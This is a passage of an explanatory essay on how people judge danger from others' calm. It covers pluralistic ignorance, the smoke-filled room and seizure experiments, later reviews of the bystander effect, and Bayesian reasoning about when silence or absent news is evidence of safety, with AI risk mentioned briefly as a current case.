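# Social proof of alarm: how people and institutions read danger from one another's calm

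## What does it mean to judge danger by other people's reactions?

People often judge whether something is dangerous by how worried others seem. Swimmers assume a beach is safe because others are in the water, and office workers who hear a bell look to see whether their colleagues are getting up. This is an example of what psychologists call social proof, which means treating what other people do or say as evidence of what is true or appropriate. When nobody shows alarm, people tend to conclude that there is little to be alarmed about. Social psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, mainly by staging emergencies in front of bystanders. In the best-known experiment, they let smoke into a waiting room. Economists, philosophers and researchers on risk and public opinion have since worked on parts of the same problem.

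In a comment on Waring's *Murakami's Underground* (2006), a blog essay about the 1995 gas attack on the Tokyo subway, a commuter recalled a burning smell on another train that slowly became a faint haze before anyone spoke. Once someone did, the passengers acted together. They got up, looked for the source, moved to the next car and told the guards at the station. The commuter wrote that they would soon have gone to the driver on a coach, but didn't use the train's intercom because they were worried about over-reacting.

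The hazard in this story is whatever was burning and the harm it could do. Each passenger's private concern is separate from the hazard, and both are separate from visible alarm, meaning concern that others can observe. For some minutes there was a possible fire in the carriage and at least one uneasy passenger, but no visible alarm. Passengers could as easily have stampeded over a harmless smell of brakes. A passenger has direct access only to her own concern and to the alarm that others show. She has to infer the hazard and what the other passengers privately think.

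### The basic terms

A train passenger relies on social proof when they smell burning, see thirty people reading and decide that it must be the brakes. Visible alarm would be somebody standing up or asking aloud what the smell is. In a whole society, visible alarm takes the form of speech, protest, resignation, press coverage or official action.

A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe, such as "nobody else here thinks this is a fire". People act on such beliefs as well as on what they themselves think about the fire. *Which Expectations to Follow*, a paper on coordination games, gives the example of mass protest. Joining a huge crowd can help bring down a government, while joining a handful of people achieves little and may lead to a fine or prison. Someone deciding whether to march therefore has to consider what others will do, even if she is sure of the cause.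 The passenger deciding whether to speak faces a milder version of the same problem.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think, as when thirty passengers are uneasy and each supposes that the other twenty-nine are not. Researchers disagree about how strictly to define it. Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen set four conditions in *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance*: everyone in the group privately believes some proposition, thinks that all the others believe the opposite, acts contrary to their own belief, and takes the others' actions as strong evidence of what those others believe. In one of their examples, no student in a class has followed the lesson, but none asks a question because each concludes from the silence that the rest understood.

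The last two conditions rule out some collective mistakes. Bjerring and colleagues imagine fifty young Danes, strangers to one another, who all avoid Facebook and think it a waste of time. Each would guess that the others like it, because most young Danes use it. All fifty are wrong, but the three philosophers do not count the case, because none of the fifty has pretended to like Facebook or watched the others. The looser definition does count it. The strict definition better describes a carriage, where passengers can see one another. The looser one is more practical for a country of strangers, because a survey can record what people think and what they suppose others think, but will seldom show why they suppose it.

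Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each person's sense of duty to act when others could act instead. In the carriage, each passenger sees the intercom and assumes that somebody closer to it will press the button. This can happen even when nobody is mistaken about what the others think. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander intervention in emergencies*, isolated this effect by keeping the other listeners out of sight, so participants could not misread their calm. Participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure, believing either that they alone could hear it or that one or four others could too. Those who believed that others were listening felt less personal responsibility and were slower to report the seizure.

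A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Thirty people can each smell smoke without knowing that the others smell it too. If one of them says loudly that something is burning, they all hear it and know that the others heard it. Taken literally, the definition requires an endless series of thoughts about other people's thoughts, which no mind can complete. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose that people keep track of only a few layers and otherwise assume the rest when an event is witnessed publicly. Participants in their two studies did reason this way, though they sometimes carried the inference too far or confused who knew what. This fits the commuter's story, in which everybody got up in the second after the first remark, although the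 haze can hardly have thickened much in that time.

### Why people rely on one another

It is usually sensible to take a cue from others, because hardly anyone can check a hazard in person. A train passenger who smells burning cannot inspect the wiring under the floor, just as she cannot test her drinking water or run a trial of her blood-pressure tablets. Looking around the carriage takes little effort, and other passengers may know things that she does not. One may have taken this line for years and know that the brakes always smell on this bend, another may be an electrician, and a third may be sitting nearer to the source. A fire would endanger them too, so they have a reason to react if they have noticed anything.

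The Tokyo attack gives an example of the habit working. On 20 March 1995, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo pierced bags of the nerve agent sarin with umbrella tips on three subway lines. Japan's Ministry of Justice counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. One survivor, whose account the ministry publishes, boarded the third car of a Hibiya Line train for a 51-second ride to the next station. The air grew heavy, people moved towards the back of the car and the person beside him started coughing. At the next station he changed cars, "maybe out of a sense that something was happening". Looking back, he saw liquid across the floor of the third car and two people having seizures. He had no idea what sarin was doing to him, and much of his evidence of danger came from the movement of strangers.

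Bjerring and colleagues say that behaviour is typically a good, though fallible, guide to what people believe, and that everybody uses it constantly. They also argue that perfectly rational people can end up in pluralistic ignorance. If they are right, worried passengers in a carriage could all sit still without any of them being irrational.

One objection is that the uneasy passenger knows her own face doesn't show her unease, so she has some reason to suspect the other faces. The psychologists Miller and McFarland, whom Bjerring and colleagues quote, describe the victims of pluralistic ignorance as knowing that their own behaviour belies what they feel. It seems right for her to discount the calm around her somewhat, but how far depends on how many of the others are likely to be pretending too, which is what she was trying to find out by looking at them.

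Relying on others also fails when none of them is examining the hazard, and this weakness is harder for a passenger to correct. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, quoted in the essay *Bystander Apathy*, points out that in an unclear emergency everyone else is probably looking for social evidence too, and that people who like to appear unflustered look for it calmly. Thirty calm faces in the carriage then give no more information about the smell than one would, although they feel like thirty separate checks.

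### Three reasons for a calm crowd

The people in a quiet carriage may know that it is safe, they may be waiting for one another to react, or they may be worried and hiding it.

Other people's calm is worth copying if they know that the situation is safe, but people can be sure without knowing anything. Yoko Iizuka, one of the Tokyo passengers whom the novelist Haruki Murakami interviewed for his book *Underground*, said that she recognised an emergency but that it did not occur to her that it could be serious, because Japan was such a safe country. Her confidence came from the country's reputation, not from the air in the train. Kiyoka Izumi, whose testimony appears in an extract from the book at AbeBooks, found that her breathing had suddenly stopped. She put it down to feeling unwell that morning, then wondered whether it was a sign that her grandfather had died. A stranger across the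 aisle might have thought that both women had considered the danger and decided they were safe.

Some passengers wait because they have not decided what the smell is and want more information, which is how pluralistic ignorance starts. Others have decided, and are waiting for someone else to act. Game theorists call this second situation the volunteer's dilemma: one person has to act, but acting is a nuisance, so everyone would prefer that someone else do it. An article in Behavioral Scientist explains the bystander effect, the finding that each person is less likely to step in when more people are present, as simply rational behavior in this game.

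A small calculation shows why. Suppose that an unreported fire would cost every passenger 4 units of harm, and that speaking up costs the speaker 1 unit of bother and embarrassment. If everyone follows the same strategy, the game settles where speaking and staying quiet come out equally bad, so the chance that all the others stay quiet must be one in four. With N passengers, the probability p that any one of them speaks then satisfies

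(1 − p)^(N − 1) = 1/4.

For two passengers, p is 75%, and both stay silent about 6% of the time. For ten, p falls to about 14%, and the chance that nobody speaks rises to about 21%. A fuller carriage is therefore more likely to stay completely silent, even though everyone in it has correctly recognised the fire. As the Behavioral Scientist article points out, the model assumes common knowledge of the situation. It therefore applies to people who all understand the danger, and is of little use for explaining the behaviour of people still trying to work out what a smell means.

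*Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* develops the same idea as a rival to diffusion of responsibility, the older account in which a sense of duty weakens as more people share it. In the newer account, each bystander works out what the others know, including what they know about him, and holds back when he thinks they will feel compelled to help. Both accounts predict much the same silence in a crowded carriage, but they differ over what a bystander should do when he learns that the others know that he knows. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (2019) reports that people are highly sensitive to the difference between common knowledge and knowledge that is private or merely shared, and that bystanders are among those who use this distinction strategically.

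Hiding is different again, because the person is already worried but keeps it to herself. On a train, the motive is mostly embarrassment. Psychologists call this audience inhibition, and EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists it among the factors that Latané and Darley identified. Where the penalties are heavier, economists speak of preference falsification, in which social pressure leads someone to publicly express a view she does not hold. *Modelling conditionally respected social norms* (Ross and Wang, 2025) describes the model of Timur Kuran, who developed the idea. In it, a person weighs what a public statement will do to her reputation against the satisfaction of saying what she thinks. Most people keep quiet while the harm to their reputation would outweigh that satisfaction. A few care so much about sincerity that they speak regardless, and if enough of them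 do, speaking becomes less damaging to everyone else's reputation.

Ross and Wang complain that researchers have not kept this apart from pluralistic ignorance. The distinction matters for a frightened crowd because better information about other people's opinions may be all that someone needs if she is merely mistaken about them, but it will not help someone who hides her worry and is right about how they would treat her if she spoke. In practice the two overlap. The commuter with the intercom was afraid of looking foolish, and was probably also wrong about how foolish using it would have seemed to the other passengers.

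None of this is visible from the outside. Ikuko Nakayama, another of Murakami's interviewees, could not bear the air in her carriage and turned round to open the windows. Nobody else reacted or spoke. As far as she could tell, the others might have thought the air was fine, been waiting for someone to say something, or been as frightened as she was. Waring's essay describes what some passengers on the affected trains were thinking. Several thought their symptoms were a cold getting worse. One man watched the bag leak onto the floor while his sight dimmed, and told himself that it was only two more stops to the office. These differences came out only in long interviews the following year.

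Nakayama, who had lived in the United States, thought Americans would have made a scene, and Waring agrees with her. Some of Waring's readers doubted it, and one described London commuter trains as full of people studiously avoiding each other's eyes. The disagreement matters because passengers can infer less from silence on a train where nobody ever talks.

The way a calm ends can sometimes show what caused it. Support for the communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed so quickly in the late 1980s that Kuran inferred many people had been concealing their views for years. Ross and Wang add that pluralistic ignorance usually wears off slowly and unevenly, as people get better information about one another. By this test, the commuter's fellow passengers had been worried for some time, since they all rose at the first remark. But the test works only after the silence has broken, which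 may be too late if the hazard is serious.

A new technology puts a whole society in the position of the passengers in the carriage. Most people cannot test it, so they look to the press, officials, experts and their neighbours, and see either general calm or alarm among only some of them. How could anyone tell, before any harm occurs, whether the calm people know the technology is safe, are waiting for one another to react, or are hiding their worry?

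Artificial intelligence is the main current case because some of the people who build the most capable systems publicly warn that these systems could cause a catastrophe, but keep building them. Few outsiders can examine the systems, so the public and legislators have to judge the danger largely by how worried other people seem.

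## What did the smoke-filled room experiments find?

For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley invited male students at Columbia University to talk about life at an urban university. While each student filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, whitish smoke began to puff through a small vent in the wall, and it kept coming until it was hard to see across the room. The researchers watched through a one-way window and stopped the trial if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of a student first noticing it.

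Twenty-four students waited alone, and 18 of them (75%) reported the smoke. They usually went over to the vent, sniffed at it or put a hand in it, hesitated, and then went to find somebody. Ten other students each sat with two actors, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and carried on writing. Only one of the ten reported it. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes, waved the fumes away and kept working on the questionnaire.

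The remaining 24 students sat in eight groups of three, with no actors. Somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight groups (38%).

Comparing the 75% reporting rate for students alone with the 38% rate for groups of three understates the effect of company, because a group counts as reporting if any member does. If each member independently had a 75% chance of reporting, all three would stay silent in only 1/64 of groups (0.25³), so about 98% of groups would report. Under the same assumption of independence, a group rate of 38% implies that company cut each student's chance of reporting from 75% to about 15%.

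Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the low reporting rate. Even if only 50% of people alone would report the smoke, 88% of groups should have reported it, and three or fewer groups out of eight would do so only about once in 800 tries. The 10% figure is much less certain because it comes from ten people, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 40%.

### Misreading the smoke, or fearing embarrassment

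Most of the students who reported the smoke were not sure there was a fire. They told interviewers afterwards that the smoke looked strange and seemed worth checking. Those who had stayed put said they had decided it was not a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Several thought the researchers had let in smog to make the room feel like a city, and two students from different groups suggested it was a truth gas meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all the students said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

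Other people's calm could have kept these students in their seats by changing what they thought the smoke was. Or the students could have still suspected a fire but feared looking foolish in front of the others. Latané and Darley favoured the first explanation. They thought the students fell into pluralistic ignorance, each taking the others' calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless.

The interviews fit that account but are weak evidence for it. A student who had sat in thick smoke for six minutes had a good reason to say he never believed there was a fire, because otherwise he would have to admit that he was too embarrassed to mention the smoke. The students also denied that the others had influenced them, but the difference between the conditions shows that many of them were wrong.

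An experiment on seating provides better evidence. Darley, Teger and Lewis (1973), in *Do Groups Always Inhibit Individuals' Responses to Potential Emergencies?*, had students draw while a workman seemed to have an accident in the next room, with a loud crash and groans. Of the students working alone, 90% responded, compared with 80% of pairs sitting face to face and 20% of pairs sitting back to back. If embarrassment were the main problem, the facing pairs should have done worst, because each student was in full view of the other. But unlike the smoke, which came in gradually and startled nobody, a crash makes people jump before they can compose their faces. A student who saw his partner jump learned that somebody else had taken the noise seriously.

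Embarrassment still seems to play some part. In 1976 Latané and Darley reported an experiment in which closed-circuit television let a participant see another bystander, be seen by him, both or neither. Being seen made people less likely to help, as did seeing someone else do nothing, and the two together had the largest effect. So reinterpreting the smoke probably explains more of the inaction in the waiting room than fear of looking foolish does.

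If other people's calm works mainly by changing what someone thinks is happening, it should matter little when the emergency is obvious. Russell Clark and Larry Word tested this in 1972 with a maintenance man who fell off a ladder out of sight and cried out in pain. Everyone went to help, whether alone or in groups of two or five. When the researchers left out the cry and people heard only the fall, far fewer helped. A later experiment, reported in The Psychologist, varied the danger instead. When a small, skinny man became violent towards a woman, 50% of lone participants went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When the man was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%.

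A crowd may even make a serious event look more serious. Vázquez-González, Nardi-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, describe earlier research in which people read about harassment on public transport. When the story included more passengers, readers judged mild incidents less serious and severe incidents more serious. This is the pattern we would expect under the interpretation account, although the scenes were imagined and people are poor at predicting what they would do in real ones.

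### When bystanders cannot see one another

In the seizure study, which Darley and Latané published in the same year, participants could not see one another, so they could not mistake one another's calm for a sign of safety. Of those who believed that they alone could hear the victim over the intercom, 85% reported the seizure before his microphone cut out. The figure was 62% for those who thought one other person was listening and 31% for those who thought four others were. The average response time across the three groups rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166. No one who failed to report the seizure within three minutes reported it later.

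The people who failed to help were in a very different state from the students who kept working in the smoke. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these people were still torn between the shame of doing nothing and the fear of overreacting or spoiling the experiment, and had not decided against helping. Neither they nor the students who decided the smoke was steam reported anything, so the two groups look the same in the numbers.

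To estimate the victim's chance of getting help from anyone, Darley and Latané combined the individual rates into hypothetical groups, using the same formula as for the smoke. By the end of the seizure, a lone bystander would have reported it 85% of the time, at least one of two bystanders 86%, and at least one of five 84%. Diffusion of responsibility made each person less likely to act, but the extra people made up for it. Help was slower with more bystanders, however. After 45 seconds, the victim's chance of having been helped was about 50% with one bystander and zero with five.

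A group of people who could not see one another did about as well as one person, while three students who could see one another in the smoke did half as well. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the kind of emergency and the sex of most of the participants, but the comparison suggests that seeing others stay calm discourages people from acting more than knowing that somebody else could act.

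Darley and Latané designed the seizure study with the murder of Kitty Genovese in mind. She was stabbed to death outside her home in New York in 1964, and the *New York Times* wrote that 38 neighbours had watched without calling the police. In that account, the neighbours were behind their own windows and could not easily see how the others were reacting. Historians have since cast doubt on the account. Barleben and O’Mahony write in *Bystander Effect* that it is unclear whether any neighbours heard her cries and failed to alert the authorities. The experiments' findings don't depend on the story, but it helped to spread the belief that crowds do nothing, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

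### How well the effect has held up

Latané and Steve Nida reviewed the first decade or so of this research in 1981. Barleben and O'Mahony report that people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of lone participants helped, compared with less than 53% of those in groups.

Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, reexamined the same studies to see how often the victim got help from anyone. After he corrected a small arithmetic error in the original review, at least one person helped in an estimated 89% of groups whose members were separated from one another, compared with 82% of lone bystanders. Larger groups of separated bystanders were also more likely to produce a helper. Groups whose members could see or talk to one another showed no such gain. On average, a lone bystander helped 61% of the time, at least one member of a pair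 51%, and at least one member of a trio 49%.

Stalder bases his explanation on Latané and Nida's point that separated bystanders experience only diffusion of responsibility, while those who can see one another also copy each other's inaction and worry about being judged. He suggests that diffusion alone may be too weak to outweigh the advantage of having more people. He warns that the two sets of studies may differ in other ways, so the pattern is a correlation across experiments and not a direct test. It is consistent with the contrast between the smoke and seizure experiments.

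*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) is a larger review of research from the 1960s to 2010, with 105 effect sizes and more than 7,700 participants. Overall, the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). If helpfulness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who is alone will be more helpful than a randomly chosen person in company about 60% of the time. The effect is real but far smaller than in the smoke study, so anyone who knows only that experiment will overestimate it.

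The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and when stepping in risked physical harm. Fischer and colleagues argue that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, and that other bystanders can offer physical support against an attacker. Only the first reason is very relevant to smoke. The effect was also weaker when the other bystanders were not strangers, and when they were ordinary participants rather than actors told to do nothing. The last difference matters for the 10% figure because few real crowds contain two people determined not to react.

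Levine, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, interpret the same review as showing that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. Their claim is slightly stronger than the review's own summary, in which the effect weakens in dangerous situations and disappears or reverses only in some.

Street cameras have since let researchers watch real emergencies. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim. The average conflict had about 16 bystanders, just under four of whom intervened. The odds that someone would intervene rose by a factor of 1.1 with each additional bystander.

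This finding is compatible with the laboratory work. Philpot and colleagues say that they did not test whether individuals hold back in company, because they looked at whether anybody stepped in during each conflict, not at how likely each person was to do so. If 16 people each acted independently and had a 14% chance of stepping in, somebody would do so in 91% of cases. The groups of three in the smoke experiment imply almost exactly the same individual rate. People on the street could therefore be as inhibited as those in the laboratory, and the victim would still usually get help.

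The 91% figure also has limits. Camera operators recorded what they noticed in city-centre nightlife areas, where many bystanders had probably been drinking, and the researchers counted a calming gesture as an intervention. Earlier studies, using police files and observers in bars, had put the rate anywhere from 11% to 74%. More importantly for the smoke study, a fight is easy to recognise, so bystanders don't need to look at one another to work out what is happening.

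### From a waiting room to a whole society

People have applied the smoke study to hazards much larger than a fire. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, used it to explain why people might not react to such hazards. No experiment has tested this extension, and some parts of it are much more plausible than others.

The effect of ambiguity seems likely to carry over to slow hazards, such as a chemical building up in drinking water. These resemble the smoke more than the crash, because there is no moment at which everyone visibly jumps. People have time to compose themselves before anyone looks at them. Like the students, they may not notice that they are taking their cue from others. Someone who has found a harmless explanation may also keep it while the signs of danger increase, as nine students did while the room filled with smoke.

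The timescale is a poorer match. The students had six minutes and no way to look anything up, while people in a society facing a slow hazard have years to run tests, read, argue and change their minds. In the seizure study, students in cubicles who had not acted within three minutes never did, but that is little evidence of what people do over a decade.

Total silence is also rare when many people know about a hazard, whereas three students can easily all stay silent. If only one person in a thousand were willing to speak up, a group of ten thousand who knew about the hazard would almost certainly include several who did. The harder problem is getting anyone else to take up the alarm those few raise.

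In the waiting room, a single report to the experimenter was enough, but raising the alarm does not always lead to action. During the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in 2020, bystanders made 205 spoken interventions in under twelve minutes, 177 of them addressed to the police, according to a count by Levine and colleagues. The bystanders recognised the emergency, told one another and the officers what they saw, and did not wait for someone else to go first. The officers occasionally responded to their concerns but did not change what they were doing. This case is unusual because the people with the power to act were causing the harm, but in any large hazard most people can only alert someone else, who has to decide what to do.

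People's calm may also be better informed outside the laboratory. Latané and Darley's actors would not share what they knew about the smoke, and the other students knew nothing about it. In a society, some calm people may have checked for danger, for example by testing the water. The experiments cannot show how reliable such calm is as evidence of safety, because the researchers staged only apparent emergencies and counted every silence as a failure, even though the students who decided there was no fire were right. They never released ordinary steam through the vent to see how often people on their own would raise a false alarm.

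## When is the absence of alarm evidence of safety?

How much a quiet waiting room should reassure someone who sees smoke depends on how often people stay quiet when smoke is dangerous and how often they stay quiet when it is harmless. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio of silence. Silence is evidence of safety when this ratio is below 1, and the evidence is stronger the closer the ratio is to zero. At a ratio of exactly 1, people are equally likely to stay quiet whether or not there is danger, so their silence isn't evidence either way.

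### Bayes' rule for silence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, write it in terms of odds. Applied to silence about a danger, it becomes

odds of danger after silence = odds of danger before × likelihood ratio of silence.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new products are dangerous, so a shopper who picks one at random has a 10% chance of getting a dangerous one. People raise false alarms over 90 of the 900 harmless products, leaving 810 without complaints. If they also raise the alarm over 90 of the dangerous products, only 10 dangerous ones go unreported. A shopper who picks a product without complaints then has a risk of 10 in 820, or about 1.2%. But if people raise the alarm over only 20 of the dangerous products, 80 go unreported, and her risk is 80 in 890, or about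 9%. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of no alarm for a dangerous product divided by that for a harmless one, is 1/9 in the first case and 8/9 in the second.

The shopper can't tell from silence alone which of these situations she is in. She also needs to know how good people are at noticing and reporting this kind of danger. Where they are bad at it, their alarms are weaker evidence too. Half of the products that people complain about are dangerous at the 90% rate, compared with 18% at the 20% rate.

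This arithmetic contradicts the popular motto that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, used it in 2002 when weapons inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows why it is usually wrong. If a search is more likely to find evidence when the weapons exist than when they don't, it is also less likely to find nothing when they exist, so finding nothing must lower the probability that they exist. The proof doesn't establish by how much.

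The absence of alarm is evidence of safety only if somebody has looked for danger. If nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, Stephens writes, the lack of reports is not even slight evidence that it has none. The inference also fails if somebody removes the signs. His example is a cabin with no bear tracks in the snow outside. This would normally suggest that no bear had visited, but a friend staying there likes to cover tracks up. *Arguing from Ignorance* sets similar conditions for reasoning from a lack of evidence: an extensive search, and a "closed world", in which the available information is complete enough that a true claim would show up in it.

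Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted by Econlib, makes the stronger claim that absence of evidence is always evidence of absence, though he allows that it can be very weak evidence. Animals seldom leave fossils, so a missing fossil proves little. His disagreement with Stephens matters little in practice, because a likelihood ratio of 0.99 would change the shopper's belief only slightly more than a ratio of 1, which would not change it at all.

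The ratio can also rise above 1, which makes silence evidence of danger. This happens when the silent person would have liked to reassure others. Young and colleagues give the example of someone who says nothing when accused of an affair. Most people would deny a false accusation, so silence suggests a denial would have been a lie.

In a test of this reasoning, 325 British participants read about a politician ignoring a question about an expert report on the government's tax reforms. When the question was whether the reforms had made the nation richer, participants took the silence as a sign that the reforms had not. They drew a stronger conclusion when the finance minister stayed silent than when a junior politician who probably had not seen the report did, and when the question came in parliament, where lying was illegal, than when a journalist asked it in the street. A Bayesian model using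 a separate group's starting assumptions accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers, but there were only eight averages, and the story made the politician's knowledge and motives unusually clear.

Whether silence is reassuring depends on who is silent. A customer should worry more if a manufacturer that could be punished for lying refuses to say whether its product is safe, but can worry slightly less if a neighbour who owns the product has never mentioned a problem.

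### "I would have heard about it by now"

People mostly learn about distant dangers from the news, so they often take a lack of news as a good sign. Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, has worked out when this is justified. He studies coverage-supported inference, which means concluding that something is false because one would have heard by now if it were true. In the Illinois Times, he describes telling a friend that extreme poverty had fallen sharply around the world over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard. In Goldberg's example of the same reasoning working well, anyone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely assume that it is still standing.

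Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, sets out Goldberg's five conditions for a belief based on the absence of reports to be reliable enough to be knowledge. One is that the listener has come across no report. The other four concern whether a report would have reached her, and any of those four can fail to hold for a new technology.

The absence of alarm is evidence of safety only if some source covers the subject. Every large newspaper would cover a war, but a two-year-old technology may not be part of any journalist's or official's job. Readers can be slow to notice such gaps. Goldberg points out that many people still expect the local coverage they used to get, although the number of local news outlets has fallen dramatically. Residents who would once have read about a leak at a nearby factory may take the lack of news as a sign that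 there has been no leak.

The source must also be able to find out whether there is a danger. A reporter can see whether a tower has fallen, but not whether a new plastic causes cancer in one user in ten thousand. To learn that, she needs someone to run a large study and publish it. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that evidence has to spread beyond whoever first detects it. If the only people able to test a technology work for the company that sells it, a finding may go no further than the company.

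The absence of alarm is evidence of safety only if the source has had enough time to raise one. If Canada declared war on the United States, someone in Manhattan would expect to learn of it within the hour, so hearing nothing for an hour is evidence that it hasn't. But if any cancer caused by a chemical would take twenty years to appear, nineteen years without reports of cancer are almost no evidence of safety, because there would be few cases to report even if the chemical were dangerous. People may still feel reassured, because by then they have grown used to the chemical.

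Finally, the report has to reach the listener. A warning in a toxicology journal does not reach most people who use the product. People who rely on a selective outlet can miss even widely published news. Goldberg gives the example of a devoted Fox News viewer who dismisses reliable reports about climate change because he has not seen them on Fox.

The listener hears an alarm about a real danger only if all four conditions hold, so the probability of hearing one is the product of the separate probabilities. Suppose that a dangerous technology has a 70% chance of meeting each condition, given that it has met the ones before. The listener then hears of only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of real dangers, which is close to the bad case for the shopper. Silence can therefore be nearly worthless as evidence of safety even when each condition usually holds. For her to hear of 90% of real dangers, each condition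 would have to hold about 97% of the time.

Goldberg doesn't expect people to be right every time. As Bayruns García explains, a person can be justified in an inference from the absence of news even if her newspaper was unable to report anything for an hour, provided that the news usually gets through and she is properly sensitive to the conditions that make this likely. Someone who has never thought about whether anybody covers a subject does not meet that standard, even if she turns out to be right.

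People often use the inference "I would have heard" to end an argument. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, describes it as a way to dismiss surprising claims with minimal discussion. The person using it has usually just heard the claim from someone, so she is weighing one report against the absence of others. That is reasonable if a colleague has misheard something about Canada, but less reasonable if he has first-hand knowledge of something that newspapers rarely investigate.

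### When the coverage is biased

Bayruns García's main example is Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s. He overhears a co-worker say that the police keep stopping Black drivers in his neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. Jim decides this can't be true, because he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. In the example, the claim is true, and racial injustice is the reason Jim has not read about it.

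Bayruns García describes two ways this can happen. First, reporters may disbelieve people who are telling the truth. The residents most likely to know about unfair police stops are Black, and a prejudiced reporter will tend to find them less trustworthy and leave their accounts out of the newspaper. Second, the story may appear only in a newspaper that few people see. *Freedom's Journal*, a Black-owned newspaper published in New York from 1827 to 1829, answered an article in the *New-York Evening Post* that had portrayed enslaved people as generally contented. It had less money than its white-owned competitors. A newspaper with little money struggles to pay for staff, distribution and advertising, and readers may take the cheap paper it is printed on as a sign of poor reporting.

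Jim would also struggle to discover the problem, because he would normally learn about the local press's failings from the local press. If he shares the reporters' prejudice, he is also unlikely to believe a Black colleague who tells him about them. This is the most troubling part of the argument for anyone who relies on silence, because the people with the worst coverage may have the least reason to suspect it.

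One objection is that Jim relies on the newspaper's good record on news in general, so his belief about the police is false but justified. Bayruns García considers the reply that, in a city like Detroit, racial injustice may make up most of the news worth reporting, so a newspaper that misses it is not reliable about news in general either. Bayes' rule suggests a simpler reply. The strength of the newspaper's silence as evidence depends on how often it would report unfair police stops if they were happening, not on how well it covers baseball.

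The simpler reply has its own difficulty, because the more narrowly Jim defines the subject, the fewer past cases he has for judging how well the newspaper covers it. A new technology has no past cases, so people have to guess from how well the press and officials noticed the dangers of older technologies.

Bayruns García writes about race in North America, but says that other widespread injustices could undermine coverage in the same way. This might also apply to physical hazards. A factory's workers and neighbours are likely to be the first to notice that it is making people ill, and if reporters and officials don't take them seriously, no one else will hear about it.

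His argument does not count against all coverage-supported inferences, or even all those that rely on biased coverage. It does not affect the Eiffel Tower case, and a press biased towards alarm can make silence stronger evidence of safety. Suppose a product again has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and newspapers report 99% of real dangers but also raise false alarms about half of all harmless products. Their alarms would be hard to take seriously, but a product they had raised no alarm about would have only about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. Silence becomes less reassuring when people with real evidence of danger are not heard.

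### Three quiet students

So far each calculation has involved one alarm that either sounds or does not. In practice people look at several other people, and more calm faces make them more confident that they are safe. Whether that added confidence is justified depends on how those other people came to be calm.

If the three students in each group of the smoke study had decided independently, all three would have stayed silent in about 1.6% of groups, or one in 64. All three stayed silent in five of the eight groups (62.5%), forty times that rate.

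Suppose, for simplicity, that nobody ever reports harmless steam. A visitor who thinks there is a 10% chance of fire walks in on three quiet students. Students who were alone stayed silent in a quarter of real emergencies, so if he treats the three as independent judges, he multiplies the odds of safety by 64 (4 × 4 × 4) and concludes that the chance of fire is below 0.2%. But groups of three stayed silent in 62.5% of real emergencies, so he should multiply the odds by only 1.6, which leaves the chance of fire at about 6.5%. A single student sitting calmly alone would have been better evidence than all three, reducing the chance to 2.7%.

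The figure of forty is rough because there were only eight groups, and the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 58. Being in a group probably also discourages false alarms, which makes a group's silence slightly more informative than this calculation assumes. If each student alone would report harmless steam 10% of the time and groups almost never did, the factor would be about 30, so counting the three students separately would still be a serious mistake.

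Readers can easily make the same mistake with newspapers. Pedersen and Kallestrup note that national news agencies often rely on global ones, which in turn rely on their reporters in the field. If ten newspapers depend on one agency for foreign news and its reporter misses a story, all ten will miss it, so a reader who checks all of them is still relying on one person.

### Information cascades

Students in a waiting room influence one another all at once, but in a larger society people usually decide at different times, and later ones see what earlier ones did. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how this can mislead people who reason correctly. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices, so their own choices no longer reveal the evidence they have.

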